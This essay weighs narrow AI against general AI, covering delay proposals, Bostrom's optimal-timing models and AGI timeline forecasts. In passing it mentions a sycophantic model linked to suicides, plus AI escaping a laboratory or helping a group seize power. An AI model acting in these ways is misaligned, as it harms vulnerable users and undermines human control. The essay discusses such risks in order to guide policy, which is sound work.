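Work on helpful AI could attract money to the field or produce methods that speed up AI in general. That would shorten the time available for every other defence, and s should include that loss. 80,000 Hours replies that a few small projects add very little to the billions that companies already spend on general AI.

The reply is convincing for a fact-checker or a negotiation tool. Forethought notes that such projects might even slow general AI very slightly by drawing talented people away from it. The reply is less convincing for AI that does safety research, which Carlsmith considers the most important use. An AI that can design experiments, run them and interpret the results could do the same for research into more capable AI. Forethought accepts that some tools would have this effect and would weigh it against the benefit of having them earlier.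 Without an estimate of either, that advice isn't enough to decide whether to build a particular tool.

### Harms from narrow AI itself

Narrow AI can also be dangerous. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could do great harm with a model that was very good at biology or cyberattacks and poor at everything else. It also cites GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered users to an extreme degree and may have contributed to several suicides. Because AI has improved unevenly, Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

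Some of the recommended tools carry their own risks. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could enable extortion. According to 80,000 Hours, work on forecasting could also make AI better at planning, which is dangerous in a system with the wrong goals.

80,000 Hours replies that few people are truly malicious and that most bad decisions come from misunderstanding or failure to cooperate. This is a reasonable defence of a fact-checker, since one dishonest user can do only limited damage with it. But the argument is weak for any tool that could help a group seize power, because a single malicious group could use it to do so. 80,000 Hours accepts that each tool needs its own assessment and recommends giving many people access, so that no group gains a large advantage.

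Screening tools do well in this comparison because they are hard to use in an attack. Developers of narrow biological models can also build protections into them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that adds a hidden mark to AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The mark could help DNA suppliers recognise these designs, but only if the model's developer uses it.

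These dangers also change the deadline, because a screening tool has to be ready before a narrow model makes dangerous biology much easier, which could happen years before general AI. Transformer cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's suggestion that people think about "timelines till things get crazy" instead of timelines to AGI. Someone who expects general AI in 2045 could have as much reason to hurry with DNA screening as someone who expects it in 2028.

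## The dispute over delaying general AI to give narrow AI more time

Governments could try to delay general AI. Buterin suggested restricting computing power for a year or two while people build defences. Others want a much longer delay and expect narrow AI to provide most of general AI's promised benefits in the meantime. Whether the longer delay would be worthwhile depends mainly on how many people would die during it and how much safer it would make general AI.

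Owners of narrow systems would gain from any delay they could rely on. For the system in the worked example, a firm five-year ban on general AI would be worth as much as five years of slow adoption after general AI arrives. That would turn a loss into a gain if the median arrival time is three years. But the people who argue about delay are mostly concerned with safety and lives.

### The case for tools instead of general AI

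Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would stop developers from building systems that have all three at or above the level of the best humans, and from building superintelligence, which would go far beyond that level.

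Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI", which includes narrow systems that outperform people at one job and general systems that answer questions but leave decisions to their users. By this definition, WeatherNext and Doctronic's chatbot are both Tool AI. Systems with two of the three properties would need closer oversight.

He expects tools to transform medicine, speed up science, and improve education and democratic decision-making. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that people might lose "surprisingly little" by giving up AGI, because some of the most capable systems are already narrow, and biologists and chemists with better tools could do much of the work themselves. He calls the resulting delay in cures "a real cost", but adds that new treatments would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or social collapse.

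Aguirre proposes four ways to enforce the limit:

- **Accounting.** Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run models.
- **Caps.** Governments would set hard limits on both uses, backed by security features built into AI chips.
- **Liability.** Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without negligence. Makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.
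- **Tiers.** The most dangerous systems would need safety guarantees before anyone developed them, and specialised ones would face lighter rules.

Only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so he thinks governments could check compliance through them. In the essay's closing chapter, he leaves open the option of going beyond the limit after a global discussion and with strong safety guarantees.

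In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The statement is narrower than Aguirre's plan because it does not rule out human-level general AI, and it includes no means of enforcement. The ban would give narrow systems more time only if it also delayed general AI.

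### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The drawback that Aguirre concedes is central to the opposing argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but without it a small daily risk of death accumulates. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only if the patient is likely to live that long.

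Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which here means he counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves future generations for another paper. He also doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

In his basic model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. Launching now is then better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance of failure. This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on how good the new medicine is. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

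### How long to wait for safety

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting therefore makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. His solution amounts to launching when the remaining risk has fallen to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The variable k is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, about 0.105 for a reduction of 10 percent a year. If today's risk is p₀, the best delay is ln(p₀/p*)/k years, or zero if the risk is already below p*.

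If the risk is 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, another year of research removes about two percentage points of risk. But about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2 percent of people die because of the wait. The benefit and the harm almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of research removes five points and the best delay is 9.4 years.

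The delays in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
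| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying general AI for a long time is best when the risk starts high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while with very slow progress, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because centuries of extra life count for less while dying soon still counts almost in full. The delay falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, then rises to 8.4 years if people also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Discounting has a much larger effect when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent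 but falls by only 1 percent a year, the same discount rate lengthens the best delay from zero to 29 years.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build general AI, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, general AI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause before deployment is then 3.6 months if the risk is 20 percent today, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

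Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the first stage too. If the risk today is 20 percent, the best plan is to build general AI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings deployment forward by 3.7 years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under this plan, the owner of a narrow system would face competition from general AI after 1.3 years instead of at least five.

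He also models safety tests during the pause. A policy that launches early if the system keeps passing, and waits if it keeps failing, does better than any launch date fixed in advance.

The best date to launch general AI also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably would. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off therefore tends to favour an earlier launch. Narrow AI would weaken this argument most if it helped the old and the sick first.

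### What narrow medicine would change

Aguirre and Bostrom both accept that people would die because of a delay in general AI, and that better medicine would reduce the number of deaths. They disagree about how much narrow AI could do, and how soon.

Bostrom's main results assume that the death rate stays the same until launch. He doubts that AI just short of general AI would lower it quickly, since new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach most of the world. He thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time is more likely to be an increase, for example because specialised AI helps people make biological weapons. But he accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he agreed with a reader that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline.

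The table shows how much difference this could make according to the formula, assuming that safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year and that narrow medicine lowers the death rate immediately.

| Cut in the death rate | Best delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 10% | none | 1.5 years | 10.2 years |
| 50% | none | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
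| 90% | 10.5 years | 23.6 years | 32.3 years |

Cutting the death rate by 10 percent would be a huge achievement for narrow AI, but it adds only about ten months to a delay that is already worthwhile. Halving the death rate adds about six years, but that would require something like eliminating both cardiovascular disease and cancer, which together cause roughly half of all deaths. Medical progress has less effect on the best delay when safety improves faster. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work halves it every year, halving the death rate extends the best delay from 2.6 to 3.6 years.

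The date of the medical advance matters too. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, halving the death rate changes the best delay only if it happens within about three years. If it happens later, too many people die waiting for it, and launching after eight months is still better. If the risk starts at 50 percent, even a halving that is ten years away extends the best delay from 9.4 to 15.3 years, because the launch would already be delayed for most of that decade.

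Bostrom runs a more extreme test, in which the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as general AI exists but before anyone deploys it. In his five-year scenario, the best pause lengthens from 3.6 months to 1.3 years if the risk is 20 percent today, and from 1.3 to 6.1 years if it is 50 percent. The increase is limited because the fastest safety gains come early and because he discounts future life at 3 percent a year.

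One reader objected that the paper treats such advances as a side case and never estimates how likely they are. The criticism is fair because just expecting a treatment can change the decision. In Bostrom's own example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI, with as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would bring today.

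### How large the cost of delay is now

Bostrom's death rate is also too high for short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model uses 2.5 percent because it assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and are equally likely to die at any age. The actual death rate among people alive today will be lower over the next few years and rise as they grow old.

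This changes some of the results a lot. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a constant death rate of 0.8 percent gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. So even from Bostrom's own standpoint, and with no help from narrow medicine, a delay of several years looks much better than it does in his table.

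Aguirre's position has the opposite weakness. In *Engineering the future*, he says that if people wait until AGI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is roughly true if the delay is short. But about 600 million of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay, and most of today's population would die during a fifty-year delay unless medicine improved a great deal.

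### Whether future people count

Anyone who cares about future generations has more reason to wait, because human extinction would also prevent all the lives that could follow. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20 percent, falling by 10 percent a year, the optimal delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

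Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the other risks humanity faces while it waits. In a calculation of this kind, the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replaces the death rate. If that risk were 0.1 percent a year, the best delay in the same case would be about 29 years, by which time the risk from launching would have fallen to just under 1 percent. Binder was surprised at how easily launching with a risk of a few percent could still be a rational gamble.

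In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long lives for themselves. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint as a complete view, and that he studied it because it may be part of a better one. He also writes in the paper that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

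### Why gradual adoption can be best

Bostrom treats deployment as a single launch. A new technology can also enter the economy one sector at a time, starting where mistakes do the least damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

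In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever occur, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what those sectors produce. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and to about 3 percent after 40.

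A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being stuck with it, so the safest sectors should switch first. When the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly, but only where its potential damage is greater than its benefit. They give two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and when its benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little. In sectors with small potential damage, faster growth favours faster adoption.

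Private firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-damage sectors can adopt the technology freely and the others have to wait until a set date. This resembles deploying narrow AI first, but it sorts uses by potential harm rather than by how general the system is, so a narrow biological model could have to wait while a general office assistant went ahead.

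Three assumptions limit how far the result applies to general AI. People in the model learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mostly from use, trials in a few sectors would be worth more than waiting, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. The model also requires growth to stay below its 4 percent discount rate, so it cannot represent the 30 percent growth that some economists associate with transformative AI. Finally, the model treats lost output as the only harm from delay. Acemoglu and Lensman can recommend decades of caution partly because they leave out deaths that earlier cures would prevent.

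### Whether a delay would work in practice

Tools may turn into general agents, because customers will often pay more for an AI that finishes a whole project than for one that waits for instructions. Agents have improved quickly at such projects on the Remote Labor Index. In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that society could probably manage Tool AI if it stayed comparable in power to the best systems of that time, but developers have since built much more powerful systems.

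Aguirre would respond by requiring the developer of an autonomous tool to state how likely the tool is to exceed its limits and to justify that estimate, as engineers do for other safety-critical systems. In some cases, a mathematical proof could show that people can always switch the system off. He admits that this is very ambitious. The caps on computing power are a simpler safeguard because they don't depend on what a company calls its product. But as algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering the caps.

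Another worry, which Bostrom raises, is that a pause could push development into secret programmes or to less cooperative countries. Aguirre replies that winning the race would not bring the power that governments expect, because nobody could control the resulting AI. In his words, the United States and China are racing to decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". His argument gives both countries a reason to stop, but only if both believe it, because a government that thinks it can control superintelligence would still want to be first.

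Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause on its own and use its lead time for safety work. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. That lead might be enough for the 3.6-month pause in his five-year scenario, but a 1.3-year pause would require rivals or governments to agree.

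A badly run pause could also leave people less safe than no pause. If it comes too early, the public may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly once it ended. Bostrom also fears that a temporary ban could become permanent, or that enforcing it worldwide could require a dangerously powerful authority.

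Aguirre's plan avoids some of these problems because governments could start with reporting and liability before agreeing on a ban. The conditions in the October 2025 statement are meant to make a ban temporary, but one of them is a broad scientific consensus, and nobody has said how to tell when scientists have reached it.

Bostrom adds that poorly designed rules could slow useful applications without reducing the real danger. This would especially harm a plan that relies on narrow AI to save lives during the delay. Aguirre's lighter rules for specialised systems would protect a model that only forecasts storms or predicts the shapes of proteins. They would offer less protection to a medical product built on a general-purpose model, because a cap that stopped the model from improving would also hold back the product.

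## When general AI is expected and how fast it would spread

How long a ban would delay general AI depends on when it would arrive without one. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and they predict different events.

### Current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the group behind *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. They also think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

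In its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI gives March 2028 as its target for having an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company reports that it has already built an "automated research intern".

Broader groups expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) from April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, general AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100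 and, if that happened, expected it in 2050.

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, gives an unusually wide range of dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He is forecasting AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, includes older results such as a large 2023 survey of AI researchers and forecasts from the website Metaculus. Among sceptics, the economist John Quiggin is harder to place. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he says superhuman AI is 20 years away "like fusion power", a joke about a predicted date that keeps getting later.

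The table multiplies the institute's 80 percent by its panel's later answers, which gives only approximate probabilities.

| Source | Date | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | AI that meets set tests, some involving robots | About 2030 |
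| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over and doubles the rate of progress | 10% within 3 years, 50% by 2038, 90% within 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Affordable AI on sale that outperforms strong professionals | 40% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | The same | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
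| The same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Quiggin | Oct 2026 | Superhuman AI | "20 years away", in jest |

Definitions explain only part of the differences between the forecasts. Lifland and colleagues' definition requires more ability than the institute's, yet they expect AI to meet it decades sooner. The institute's conditions on sale and price make its date later, because a system that stayed inside a laboratory would not count. Those conditions alone seem unlikely to account for a 20-year difference.

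### What each method can show

Surveys measure a profession's beliefs, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that changing the framing can shift the median forecast by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The researchers surveyed in 2023 predicted that full automation of labour would come 69 years after machines could outperform people at every task. Some of that gap could be the time needed for deployment, but 69 years seems too long to be explained by deployment alone.

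Crowd forecasts and prediction markets respond to news faster than surveys do. But no forecast of general AI has yet come true or failed, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. A superforecaster's past success at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to general AI.

Models based on computing power have more reliable inputs. Chip production and investment change in fairly regular ways, and Sarma and colleagues think these trends are informative. But the modeller still has to guess how much computing power general AI needs. In August, the AI Futures Project made that guess in three ways, by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of software tasks AI can complete. All three gave similar dates for automated coding, which its forecasters found mildly reassuring. Within three months, they concluded that AI was speeding up progress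 1.7-fold, though even their most aggressive model had given that pace less than a 4 percent chance.

A more practical problem with extrapolating test scores is that the tests become less useful over time. Models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, and some test questions leak into training data. Even METR, whose measurements many forecasters use, warns that the abilities it tracks are becoming more difficult to measure, in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

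Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. This approach suits a government, which can make a contingency plan and leave it unused until it is needed. But the owner of a narrow system needs some probabilities to decide whether to spend $30 million.

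### How far the forecasts have moved

Ord cites a graph by 80,000 Hours in which the average Metaculus forecast for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year period. The system in the worked example, with a two-year lag and ten years of use, is worth $35.0 million if the median is 50 years and $0.8 million if it is five. A buyer who relied only on Metaculus would therefore have cut almost all of the project's estimated value, although the project itself had not changed.

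In the survey of researchers, the median forecasts also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by 13 years for machines that outperform people at every task and by 48 years for full automation.

Individual forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 2027. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work, was 2030. Kokotajlo's forecasts then began to move earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November expected one in 2027.

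A forecaster's expected date for general AI can move by more than a year in three months, less time than many organisations take to approve a purchase. Forecasts using several methods have mostly moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues take that consistency as evidence, but it doesn't show where the movement will stop.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines for general AI rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people have disagreed for years about when it will arrive, and they draw on different fields and kinds of evidence. Someone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that nearly all the equally well-informed people who disagree are mistaken. Ord points out that when two equally well-informed people disagree, the other person sees things more clearly about half the time.

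Many of the forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast had 2028 as the most likely single year for general AI to arrive, but gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. Its middle 80 percent ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks anyone who hears this reduced to "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

Ord would respond to such uncertainty by hedging against an early arrival while continuing some slow projects. Ord thinks people often make the mistake of picking whichever credible date is most convenient, or of waiting until the date becomes clear, when there may be time only for crude measures. A slow project such as a book takes about five years to have much effect, but Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book will probably be in time. The same reasoning would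 support deploying a narrow system that takes several years to produce a net benefit, provided that its owner could absorb the loss if general AI arrived first.

The best objection is that some forecasters have been much more accurate than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared recent forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

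Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September. If the people who expect general AI to take longest have also been the least accurate, giving their forecasts equal weight makes the range of expected dates too late as well as too wide.

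This is a good reason to move probability towards the near term, but a weaker reason to drop the later dates. The forecasts Todd scored mostly concern test results and revenue, and a person can be right about next year's mathematics scores and wrong about when AI will run a hospital department. Most forecasters underestimated what the models could do, but Todd notes that they correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. An owner worried about displacement needs forecasts of both AI capabilities and their economic effects.

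### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The sudden move to 2027 rests largely on the earlier METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate is very uncertain, although METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR's estimate from benchmarks falls to 1.4 times the earlier rate when it includes every developer's models.

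METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from AI. Lifland and colleagues used this guess to estimate their 1.7-fold speedup, which they noted was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. If progress continues at its recent rate without accelerating further, they project a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

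OpenAI's automation of research is still uneven. A November follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

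A doubling in seven months supports the short timelines, but the 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all AI research. OpenAI counts its system as a research intern because, under human direction, it can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by another of the company's measures, agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

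Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but thinks people have concluded too much from it. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute a separate claim, that an automated AI researcher would soon lead to AI that outperforms experts in every other field, because they expect a shortage of data from those fields to hinder progress. Tadepalli also suspects that growth in the computing power available for experiments explains some of the acceleration.

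If Tadepalli is right, AI research could be largely automated in 2027 while the city's plan-checking software stayed in use well into the 2030s. AI research produces code and scores that a computer can check, so it provides much more to train on than a building inspector's judgement about an unusual staircase.

### When a model exists but nobody can buy it

AI companies use their strongest models before customers can, and sometimes decide not to sell them. The AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal use of its Mythos Preview model to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. A six-week gap hardly matters to the owner of a narrow system, but the gap could be much longer if a company judged a model too dangerous to release or kept it for its own research, as the fictional OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

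Outsiders would also find it hard to tell. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them against the redacted evidence.

If a company withheld general AI for two years, narrow systems could earn income for up to two more years. The delay would not add time to prepare for the dangers, because a model inside a laboratory can still escape, be stolen or help a small group take power. The deadline for a DNA screening tool or a defence against AI hackers could therefore pass without any public announcement. The date of sale matters more to a narrow system's owner, so the institute's question about commercially available AI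 is more useful to the owner than Lifland and colleagues' question about AI that exists, whether or not it is for sale.

### Cotra on the years after general AI

People who agree on when general AI will go on sale can still disagree widely about how soon it will change the world. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra suggests that many people who seem relaxed about AI risk now expect general AI very early but large changes in the world very late. The disagreement about timelines has moved to the period after general AI arrives.

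Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI spends months improving its own software until it is vastly superhuman, while physical technology barely changes. Centuries of progress then arrive within months, weeks or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also has to automate chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain before the feedback loop gets going, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think automated science might make research modestly faster or just stop it from slowing down.

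Quiggin's argument belongs with this last group. Most of the October post is Quiggin's 2005 review of a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In it, Quiggin points out that decades of extraordinary progress in computing had hardly made transport any faster, and that the average American was spending more time in the car than a generation earlier. The argument concerns how far progress in one field spreads to others, so faster progress in AI research does not refute it.

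Cotra adds that people with the shortest timelines often define general AI less strictly, which makes the takeoff they predict look slower than it is. For example, someone who calls this year's best model AGI has to allow many years between AGI and superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues define their milestone strictly, so this criticism does not apply to them.

A narrow system is affected mainly by takeoff in its own market, which could be faster or slower than in batteries. Software that drafts contracts could lose its customers before physical technology had changed. On the fast view, however, even a hospital protected by years of regulation might lose that protection, because the regulation assumed conditions that no longer held.

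### What the forecasts do to the value of a narrow system

If general AI has a probability P of arriving within T years, the constant hazard rate is −ln(1 − P) ÷ T. The middle of Lifland and colleagues' range is a 50 percent chance in the 13 months to the end of 2027, so the rate is 0.693 ÷ 1.083, or 64 percent a year. Ord's median of 2038 is about 11.5 years away and gives 6.0 percent. The expert panel's 40 percent chance by 2050 gives 2.2 percent.

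The table shows the formula's results at these rates for the system in the worked example, again with a two-year lag, ten years of use and no residual share. Values are in millions of dollars.

| Forecast | Hazard rate | Displaced on arrival | Displaced 5 years later | Displaced 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, midpoint | 64% | −26.4 | +6.4 | +36.2 |
| Ord | 6.0% | +18.6 | +33.2 | +40.5 |
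| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2.2% | +31.8 | +38.1 | +41.0 |

If general AI displaces the system as soon as it arrives, the choice of forecast changes the value by about $58 million, nearly twice what the system costs. The difference falls to about $32 million if displacement comes five years after arrival, and to less than $5 million if it comes ten years after.

How fast general AI spreads matters most to people who expect it soonest. For someone who accepts the first forecast, assuming a ten-year delay instead of immediate displacement adds about $63 million. That is more than the whole difference between the forecasts in the third column, so the length of the delay matters more to that person than the choice of forecast. For someone who accepts the experts' dates, the same change adds only $9 million.

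The disagreement inside the first row is less important. If displacement is immediate, the system loses $21.0 million at 35 percent and $28.7 million at 65 percent, so the owner should refuse the project either way. Quick projects also become risky. The small system described earlier, which enters use after three months and needs six more to pay for itself, would have a 62 percent chance of doing so before general AI arrived, compared with 84 percent at a three-year median.

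These figures assume a constant hazard rate, which fits Ord's forecast poorly because Ord puts a tenth of the probability more than a century away. A rate that rises after three years and falls after 2038, in line with Ord's range, raises the value under immediate displacement from $18.6 million to about $21 million. With no limit on the system's use, it raises the value from $42.7 million to about $61 million. The first forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI down, so an owner who expects a pause should use a rate below 64 percent. The experts' date is for general AI that is already on sale, so any time it spends in a laboratory should not count again as a delay in displacement.

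### What would narrow the range

The next 13 months will test the earliest forecast. Someone might now give equal weight to the hazard rates of Lifland and colleagues and of the expert panel. If 2027 ends without general AI, their weight on the faster rate should fall from 50 to 34 percent, and after another year without it, to 22 percent. Even then, there would still be a substantial chance of an early arrival.

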